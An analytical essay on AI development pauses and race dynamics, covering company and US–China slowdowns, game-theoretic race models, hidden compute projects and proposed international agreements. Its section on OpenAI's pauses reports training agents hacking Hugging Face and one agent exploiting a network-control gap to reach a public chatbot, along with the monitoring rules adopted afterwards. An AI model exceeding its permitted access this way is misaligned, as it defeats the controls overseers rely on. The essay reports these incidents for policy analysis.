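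Some readers doubted Anthropic's motives for calling for a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. An analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) said a freeze would help Anthropic keep its strong position with business customers. A company gives up much less by calling on everyone to pause than by pausing itself, so the call is weaker evidence of sincerity.

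In July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures. On the first evening, 546 of the signatures came from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. The letter describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting the pace of AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

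Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and according to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company helped shape its wording. These companies are behaving like players in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. But Mowshowitz notes that one major developer, Elon Musk's xAI, was missing from the signatures. A single company that refuses to join can keep the others from slowing down.

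### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped training over safety problems twice since July, both times on its own. The first pause came after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

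The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a continuing compute overhead, whereas the pause was a one-off delay. Fortune (2026) reports that under the new procedures, automated tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

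The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then halted all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

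Rivals did not follow straight away. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, a few days before OpenAI announced its August measures, Anthropic had said its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic has usually been more openly cautious than OpenAI.

There is no sign that rivals gained much either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index in September, after the first pause. But a two-week pause is short compared with the few months that usually separate the leading companies, so a loss of position would have been hard to see.

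The pauses were also meant to repair OpenAI's own failed controls, so a competitor whose controls had worked had no particular reason to pause too. The pauses show that a leading company will stop by itself for a week or two to fix a specific fault. We can't infer from them whether a company would stop for six months because of a danger it could not yet demonstrate.

In November, after both of OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run. We would expect this order of events if restraint spreads, but Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's pauses influenced it.

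There is better evidence that companies copy each other's written policies. Anthropic (2026), announcing its revised policy, says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. But a framework requires a company to give up much less than a pause does, and Karnofsky does not believe a framework will make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own.

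### Who takes the lead, and who has influence?

If Anthropic stopped, the next company in line would take the lead, and it might not be the most reckless one. The harm depends on the difference in care between those two companies, which may be small and is hard for either of them to judge fairly. According to Carlsmith, one reason developers keep racing is the belief that their own AI will be safer, and rivals can all believe this at once. OpenAI and Anthropic swapped roles within a few months, so outsiders can't safely judge a company's caution by its reputation.

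The premise about influence has more support. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces parts of the AI laws in California, New York and the European Union to frameworks like Anthropic's. Karnofsky has found policymakers much more willing to require practices that AI companies already follow than untried ones. A company that had fallen far behind would have fewer such practices to show them.

But some of this influence came from restraint. Anthropic's rivals imitated the first version of its framework, which included a commitment to pause. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software, and it let only selected organisations use the model. Axios credits the disclosure with pushing the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for AI. Anthropic needed a frontier model to have that effect, but people also paid attention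 partly because it held the model back.

A company that drops out can still publish safety research, and Carlsmith points out that it could put more of its resources into that research. He thinks this would only partly make up for the risks that the remaining companies create. The research would also become less useful if it required the strongest models and the company no longer had access to them.

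### Burning a lead

A developer can avoid giving up its place by slowing down only as much as its lead allows. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and contrasts it with dropping out of the race. Suppose a developer is L months ahead and slows down to a fraction f of its rival's speed. The rival catches up after:

**L / (1 − f) months**

A developer with a three-month lead can stop completely for three months or work at half speed for six. Either way it gains three extra months, because in six months at half speed it does three months' worth of ordinary work. In general, a lead of L months gives the developer L months of extra time, however the developer uses it.

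Anthropic has committed to delay while it has a significant lead, which would use up that lead. To do this, the company has to know how far ahead it is, which is difficult because rivals keep their best models private for a while. If it overestimates its lead, it falls behind unintentionally, but if it waits for clear evidence, it may never use the lead at all. Carlsmith also notes that if every company races to build a lead to use later, none of them may have much of one.

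The same arithmetic limits how much one company can slow AI development by stopping. If the leading company is two months ahead and stops for a year, the best model in the world arrives about two months later than it would have. If the second-place company stops, the frontier doesn't slow down at all, unless other companies would have built on ideas or models it shared. So the premise that one company's restraint doesn't slow the rest is close to true among American companies, whose leads are short.

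Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested another way to use a lead. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research but would let everybody else use it. The others could catch up, but the frontier would not move. Howard does not want AI to slow down and was criticising Anthropic for doing the opposite. His scheme would reduce the concentration of power, but it stops working as soon as a second company catches up and keeps advancing.

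### Would slowing the United States slow China?

American politicians often oppose AI rules by arguing that China would get ahead. Lawfare quotes Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warning that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". In September, just after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

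The country argument differs from the company argument because China's progress depends partly on America's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have worse algorithms and models to steal and weaker American models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. The think tank CNAS (2026) says distillation lets Chinese developers improve faster than they could on their own, though Brookings finds that it does not fully explain their progress.

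Suppose China is 12 months behind the United States and keeps pace only by copying it. With nothing to copy, China would move at 60% of that speed. The United States then stops for 18 months.

| After 18 months | United States | China | World frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | +18 | +6 | +18 |
| American pause | 0 | +3.6 | +3.6 |

The figures count months of ordinary progress beyond today's best American model. China would catch up after a year and then have to continue on its own. An American pause would set China back by 2.4 months of progress and the world frontier by more than 14 months, leaving China in the lead.

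The United States could keep its lead by moving slightly faster than China can without help. In the example, it could continue indefinitely at just over 60% of its old speed. Nobody knows the true figure, and it would be higher if Chinese developers have more ideas of their own than American officials think. Anthropic wants the United States to stop China from evading chip export rules and copying American models. If that worked, an American slowdown would slow China less, but the United States would have a longer lead to use up while slowing down.

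*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that China expects to stay a year or two behind in AI models and hopes to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner, rather than by reaching superintelligence first. If so, the United States could slow down a little without losing its lead. But a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has little reason to hold back once it is ahead, so it may fit neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma.

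Carlsmith's concern about giving ground to authoritarian governments is partly separate from the risk of extinction. Someone could accept that an American slowdown makes extinction less likely and still oppose it because China would lead the world if humanity survived. The table near the start of this section represents that fear as the difference between 100 and 50. Without that difference, the safer country would have less reason to rush.

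### Slowing down one country's companies together

A national rule would address much of the problem with a company slowing down alone, because no American developer would fall behind another by complying. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation for this reason, though still fairly pessimistic overall. Lifland and colleagues think it may be best to start with a domestic slowdown and try to extend it abroad. They believe the US government could impose one today with almost no preparation. The government has already held back individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model because of officials' concerns.

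They suggest starting with the simplest rule and moving to better ones as the government becomes more capable:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power for customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety work (perhaps 25%).
- A ban on using any model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ends. They would choose either this or the minimum shares.
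- A limit on total risk, which independent assessors would enforce. Their example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Under the minimum shares, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety computing. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company would gain little from capabilities work it had to give away. But Chinese developers could read those results too. If companies published useful capabilities research by mistake, or because they couldn't separate it from safety work, the rule would weaken one of the proposal's own arguments for slowing down at home. Even the 1% limit in the proposal's example would allow a risk of about 11% over a year.

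### Should Anthropic pause by itself?

The debate is most heated over whether Anthropic should pause alone. Supporters want it to stop improving its models for about three months, put its resources into safety and let outsiders verify this. They hope a pause would put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said they would stop if others did, and show governments that the danger is real. Three months would give other companies little time to get far ahead.

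Opponents argue that Anthropic could probably slow down alone only once. If nobody followed, the company would lose some of its credibility as well as its lead, and governments might take its next warning less seriously. These opponents would rather Anthropic wait until researchers at more companies are worried, or until there is a specific danger that outsiders can understand.

Some of the disagreement comes from assuming a pause would be permanent. A company that announces an end date can resume if nobody joins, so it risks falling behind by roughly the length of the pause. But it has to be willing to resume, and supporters who see further development as suicidal may not want it to.

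The chance that others would follow is the biggest unknown. By the earlier calculation, it has to be more than 20% for a pause to reduce the risk, or more than 44% if there would be a 30% chance of an agreement without the pause. Those figures assume that a single rival decides the outcome and that joint restraint cuts the risk to 10%, which favors a pause. They also assume that the company would certainly win the race if it kept going, which counts against one. If it had only an even chance of winning, carrying on would mean a 55% risk, and the 20% threshold would fall to 10%.

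Anthropic could improve the odds of a joint pause by offering to pause on specific terms. It has said that it expects to pause if others verifiably do the same, but it has not named the companies that would have to join, the checks it would accept or a start date. It would lose little by making a specific offer if rivals refused, and those that say they are willing to pause would have terms to accept.

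## What happens when only some developers agree to slow down?

A joint slowdown avoids much of the trouble with slowing down alone, but developers outside the agreement could overtake its members, and members might cheat by carrying on in secret. In either case, more developers might end up equally advanced at the frontier, with less reason to take care, than if nobody had signed.

### How a ceiling closes the gap

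If developers agree not to train any model more capable than today's best, the leader has to stop at once. A developer six months behind can work at full speed for another six months, so the two are level when the agreement ends.

The table follows four invented developers for 18 months. The figures show months of ordinary progress above or below A's position today.

| Developer | Today | Ceiling for all four | Ceiling for A, B and C only | Half speed for all four |
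|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | +9 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| C | −6 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| D | −12 | 0 | +6 | −3 |

Without any agreement, A would reach +18. The ceiling therefore delays the frontier by 18 months if all four accept it and by 12 months if D stays out. Half speed delays it by only nine months but keeps the developers in the same order and the same distance apart. It also gives A more time to use its lead, since B would need six months instead of three to reach A's current level.

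If the developers in an agreement stop completely, they can delay the frontier by no more than their lead over the nearest developer outside it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

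These delays could be longer if followers depend on the leaders. In the table, D keeps its full speed after A stops. If D could manage only 60% of that speed without new American models to copy, as in the last section's example about China, it would end the 18 months just over a month behind.

Some people who want AI slowed down still oppose an early agreement among the leading companies. They argue that slowing down early would use up those companies' lead, and that extra months matter most shortly before AI becomes dangerous. By then, the careful companies might no longer be in front. These people would welcome an agreement among the leaders at that later point, or a strong global treaty at any time.

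The argument against a partial slowdown assumes that today's leading companies are more careful than the ones behind them, which is hard to establish. It also assumes that companies could reach an agreement later without practising first. If an early agreement makes a later one more likely, it could be worth giving up some of the lead.

### Why a close race could be more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models an AI race in which each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and decides once how much care to take. Care runs from 0, which makes disaster certain if that team wins, to 1, which makes its system safe. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so e measures how hostile the teams are.

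Suppose everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care s, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. Or it can win by taking slightly more than Δ less care than the leader, which is worth about s − Δ. The runner-up holds back only if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses:

**s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e**

If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster, and a ceiling that shrinks the lead to 0.1 raises that chance to 90%.

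Extra teams have a similar effect because they tend to reduce the gap between the best two. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. With e at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. But if each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters enough compared with care, more teams can make the race safer because the winner is more likely to have ability to spare.

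Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities. A leader that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut its precautions to match them. This seems to be an argument against the inspections that most proposed agreements rely on, but the result assumes that each team chooses only once and can't respond to what the others choose.

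A more recent model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also links crowded races to danger. In the model, dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

### Why shared danger may not stop a race

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) shows why developers may not hold back even though a disaster would hurt them too. It uses V for the value of the prize, π for the chance that the system is safe, D for the damage from a disaster, I for the cost of going first, and S for the share of the prize that the follower gets.

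**Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**Following: SπV − (1 − π)D**

Both developers suffer D, so it drops out when a developer compares going first with following. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be. If V is 10, π is 50%, D is 20, I is 1 and S is 10%, going first is worth −6.5 and following is worth −9.5. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead will therefore try to go first, although both would be better off if neither went ahead.

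An agreement that leaves out one capable rival doesn't remove this incentive. Members who keep their word expect −9.5, so they have a reason to leave. But the disaster is equally likely whoever goes first, so the partial agreement doesn't make the world less safe. If it delays the launch, it makes the world safer, because π rises with the time spent on safety research. The agreement backfires only if the outsider's system is sufficiently more dangerous than a member's would have been. The relative hazard in the displacement test measures how much more dangerous it is.

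*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies the same kind of race and assumes two identical players who learn about safety at a fixed rate. It acknowledges that the real race may have many players, who can choose how much to invest in safety.

### Why level rivals may find it easier to keep a deal

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed, g, below the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment.

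In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader that isn't too far above the safe level eventually stops and lets the follower race to catch up. The two companies then advance together at speed g. Catching up is therefore part of how they reach a safe agreement, whereas in the 2016 model it was the source of the danger.

The result depends on the rate of disaster if the companies race, which Fudenberg and Koh convert into a single "effective hazard". Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

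| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The companies race, and they can't sustain a safe pace together. |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing works, and racing at all times is no longer a stable outcome. |

In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and a hazard of 0.9 falls in the middle band. The leader can slow to speed g until its rival catches up. If the rival always races, the leader then races again and earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. If the rival will pace once it is level, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety. A small difference in profit can therefore keep a dangerous race going if each company expects the other to always race.

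Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies can hide new models for a while, one of them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle band, pacing lasts only if the delay in detecting new models is short enough. With the same values and a constant hazard above the safe level, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last whatever the delay. So information about rivals does harm in the 2016 model but helps here, because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they learn.

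*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives another reason to think that equality could steady an agreement. The model has a frontrunner with a lead of Δ and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. If both hold back, the frontrunner's chance of winning is:

**P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))**

A player that races while the other holds back multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718). The model sets s, the racer's level of safety, at 0.85. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much more the winner gets than the loser.

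Suppose σ is 0.1 and a racer that wins has an 85% chance of being safe. If the players are level, each gains by cheating only if W is above 0.39. If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, it never gains by cheating, but the player behind gains by cheating if W is above 0.22. The agreement is therefore more fragile when the players are unequal, because the player behind has less to lose.

Together, these models suggest that a ceiling can make an agreement easier to keep and its collapse more dangerous. Whether closing the gap does more good than harm depends on how likely the agreement is to last. But the two models that favour equality have only two players, so they don't show that four or five equally advanced developers could hold back together. They also leave out developers outside the agreement. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* predicts that cheating will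 be easier to detect when there are only a few companies, so an agreement that brings many to the frontier could be harder to police.

The effect of regulation also depends on how long the race lasts. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled races in which developers copy whichever strategies do well. When somebody can win soon, developers who ignore safety tend to win, and regulation can help if the danger is large enough. When the race is long, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks, and forcing them all to be careful then does harm. That second result assumes the benefits of faster innovation can outweigh the harm from a risky developer's failure, so it doesn't apply to a disaster that nobody survives.

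*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which developers keep learning while they wait. A temporary agreement, even one that later breaks down, is more valuable in such a race than in one where developers choose their safety level once.

### How long would a hidden project take?

Most proposed agreements limit training compute because inspectors can find large data centres. But as algorithms improve, a small secret project can catch up with a leader that has stopped. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up after 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A project with a hundredth of the compute would need about four and a half years.

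In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of k a year and the hidden project has a share x of the leader's compute:

**Years to catch up = log(1/x) / log(k)**

Halving every eight months means k is about 2.8. The other rates in the table come from Anson Ho's more recent estimate of 10× a year (with a range from 2× to 50×), which is described in the section on overhangs.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 10% of the leader's compute | 1.5% | 1% |
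|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.8× (Carlsmith) | 2.2 years | 4.0 years | 4.4 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 year | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 50× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

If Ho's best guess is right, a hidden project would catch up in less than half the time Carlsmith calculated. But all these rates come from years when thousands of researchers worked openly with a fast-growing supply of chips. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause that reduces capabilities work and the compute available for experiments. A secret project would also have trouble recruiting. If most efficiency gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a project with few chips would miss many of them.

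Progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research, and the members' discoveries might leak. Carlsmith points out that an international body would need to see a developer's technical secrets to judge whether its next model was safe. Staff who passed those secrets to a rival government would speed up its hidden project.

Even if the secret project catches up, the agreement hasn't necessarily backfired, because without it the leader would have gone beyond today's frontier years earlier. The agreement backfires if the secret project is much more dangerous than an open one, for instance because no outsider can inspect it, or if members discover it late and rush to respond.

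Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could limit compute well enough to be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending system for at least a few years. They would have to lower the compute limit as algorithms improved. He is much less hopeful about pauses lasting decades because he, like Barnett, worries about the surveillance needed to stop research on algorithms.

### How many chips could a country hide?

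Smuggling illustrates how hard it is to track chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. Court cases and news reports account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, investigators and journalists have found signs of less than half of the total.

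Smuggling isn't quite the same as cheating on a treaty. These chips had to get past American export officials, and the Chinese government had no duty to declare them. If China joined an agreement, it could help find the chips or choose to hide them, and those already missing from American records would be obvious ones to hide first.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a good test of an agreement without verification. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Carlsmith notes that the lack of effective verification let this huge programme run for many years at many sites. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed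 infected meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

The treaty arguably made things worse. It gave the Soviet programme a cover story and may have made other countries less watchful. The Soviet Union could also expand its work knowing that its main rival had stopped.

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Soviet work on them dated back to the 1920s. Without the treaty, the United States would probably still have stopped and the Soviet Union would probably still have continued. The evidence suggests that the treaty failed to stop the Soviet programme, not that it caused it. The treaty also gave the United States and Britain a rule to cite when they pressed Moscow to end the programme.

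Some differences between AI and biological weapons make an agreement to slow down AI more workable, and others make it less so. Large data centres need special chips and huge amounts of electricity, so they are easier to find than weapons laboratories, which can look like vaccine plants. Research on algorithms is harder to find, and Carlsmith compares this part with the Soviet programme. Cheating could also matter more. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, but a country that kept its promise not to build superintelligence might have no way to counter a rival that secretly built it.

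### MIRI's answer: restrict research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement meant to close these gaps. The United States and China would lead it, and it would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Several models already exceed the higher limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Because the limit is so low, followers would have less room to catch up than under a limit set at today's frontier.

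Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP and two years for one of 10²⁴. That limit is safe enough while algorithms stay the same. But if they become three times as efficient each year, after four years the same chips could do in nine days what would have taken two years.

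For this reason, the agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it is necessary, because otherwise ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs like the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

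Members would use export controls and sanctions against outsiders and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up America's lead and might fail. Leaders could eventually have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

They also see value in partial agreements, and propose building up to the full one in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust. That order reduces the danger from hidden projects, because countries would learn to check on each other before anyone gave up much.

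### Plan A: keep moving, but together

The AI Futures Project published a different proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, presents it as a proposal rather than a prediction.

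*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes how the two countries would control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use them to work on alignment while keeping them under tight control.

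Plan A deliberately uses the closing gap to give China a reason to sign, since China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. All countries would have access to the resulting AI systems. This fits the models in which evenly matched players cooperate more easily. But America would have to give up its lead, and if the deal collapsed, many developers could resume from the same point.

*Introducing Plan A* says the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or two. MIRI's proposal instead allows for a very long halt, because nobody knows how long alignment will take.

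The next risk is hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. By the formula above, a project with 1.5% of the leader's compute would take ten years or more to catch up only if efficiency improved by no more than about 52% a year, which is far below recent rates. The hidden project could also have much more than 1.5% of the leader's compute. If the leading company had 15% of the world's chips, the hidden project would have a tenth as many.

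An intelligence explosion requires AI beyond today's frontier, so the project could take longer than the formula suggests. Under the plan, most progress is also meant to come from larger computers instead of better algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. The project could take a decade, as estimated, but only if the agreement slows research on algorithms very sharply.

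A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal because it details how to make computing power visible but includes no procedures for making decisions. The lack of procedures matters for a moving ceiling because the countries would have to agree repeatedly on when to raise it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI agreements between countries, suggests that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier because each side has future benefits to protect. False accusations and private monitoring could make it harder.

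### Governments that only partly understand

Whether a partial agreement is possible depends on what governments believe. Some people fear that a government that partly understands advanced AI could be more dangerous than one that has hardly thought about it. A government that pays little attention might still slow AI because voters worry about jobs or children's safety, and one that fully understands the danger might seek a treaty. A government with a partial understanding might see how powerful AI could make it but think the main threat is that China will develop advanced AI first. It might then spend heavily on a race and treat any talk of slowing down as disloyal.

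The fear has some basis in history. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan. Both superpowers understood that nuclear weapons were extremely dangerous, but neither trusted the other, and the plan failed. Yet concern for national security can also lead to restraint. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because each feared that building more would lead to a larger arms race.

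"Awareness" combines at least two beliefs: that AI will bring great power, and that whoever builds it may lose control of it. A government that holds only the first belief has good reason to race, while one that holds both has a reason to negotiate. The danger therefore comes more from learning about the power before the risk than from knowing too little overall. Advocates seeking governments' attention could reduce this danger by explaining both at once and by distinguishing ordinary competition over technology from a race to superintelligence.

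In 2026 the American government held back individual models and agreed to share information with China, but its president ruled out slowing down. This could be the dangerous middle stage, or it could be how a government behaves on its way to an agreement. If it is the middle stage, governments can't realistically go back to ignorance, because AI companies and their rivals will keep showing them how powerful the technology is.

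## Do rules in one place push AI development elsewhere?

Strict AI rules in one country may drive developers to countries with looser ones. Critics of AI regulation often warn that this will happen, and that it will leave the world in more danger than if the strict country had done nothing.

A rule backfires by pushing AI development elsewhere only if it moves something that matters, such as training runs, companies, researchers or data centres, and the move raises the total risk. By the displacement test in the second section, a rule that stops an activity backfires only if the leakage rate multiplied by the relative hazard is more than 1. Evidence that companies would leave helps estimate the leakage rate but not the relative hazard.

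### What can move

A country can regulate the work companies do on its territory or the products they sell there. If France banned large training runs, a developer could train its models in Canada and go on selling them in France. If France instead banned the sale of untested models, moving to Canada wouldn't help, because the developer would still have to test its models or give up its French customers.

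| What might move | What makes it easy | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Moving a legal address is mostly paperwork. | Many laws follow a company's products, not its address. |
| Training runs | Staff can start and watch a run from another country. | A run needs a site with enough chips and power. |
| New data centres | Companies choose a location for each one. | Large sites need power and permits and take about two years to build. American export controls limit where the best chips can go. |
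| Researchers | Rivals abroad compete to hire them. | They have families, colleagues and visas to think about. |
| Customers | – | They stay where they are. |

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to AI products sold in Europe wherever the company is based. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, writes that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases to the public.

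### How much pollution moves when carbon has a price

Economists have studied this kind of displacement most closely in climate policy. If a country makes its factories pay for their greenhouse gas emissions, factories elsewhere may win business from them and emit more. The increase elsewhere, as a share of the cut at home, is called carbon leakage. Both amounts are measured in tonnes of gas, so carbon leakage already accounts for foreign factories being dirtier. It corresponds to the leakage rate multiplied by the relative hazard, and a carbon policy raises total emissions if carbon leakage is above 100%.

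*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes in which companies need a permit for each tonne they emit. Twenty-five of the studies used economic models to forecast leakage, the share of a scheme's emissions cuts that is offset by increases elsewhere. Their estimates ranged from −8.25% to 90% and averaged 27%. Leakage is negative when emissions elsewhere fall too, for example because cleaner technology spreads. The forecasts were about 4.7 percentage points lower for every extra 10% of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. In one model, leakage from European climate policy through lost business fell from 28% to 3% if China joined.

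Studies of what happened after emissions rules took effect found less leakage. Three studies of international trade, taken together, showed no significant effect. Four studies of whether companies shifted emissions to their own sites elsewhere also showed no significant effect on average. There was some leakage in electricity trade between American states.

The clearest effect was on investment. Companies opened more subsidiaries outside the areas with carbon prices, especially in industries that can move easily. Even China's regional pilot schemes, where the price averaged only about $5 a tonne, pushed investment to other parts of the country and abroad. Chen and colleagues can't calculate a leakage rate for a whole economy from these results, because each study follows only one channel. New subsidiaries also take years to affect emissions, so studies of trade may miss leakage that is still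 to come.

A few models put leakage above 100%, which means that climate policy in rich countries raises global emissions. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, found rates as high as 130%. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, traced the high figures to assumptions that larger producers have lower costs, companies respond strategically to each other, and customers don't care whose product they buy. It judged such outcomes unlikely in practice. Chen and colleagues also cite an American model with a leakage rate of 42%, which could exceed 100% once extra coal exports and gas production are included. None of the after-the-fact studies in their review measured a rate above 100%.

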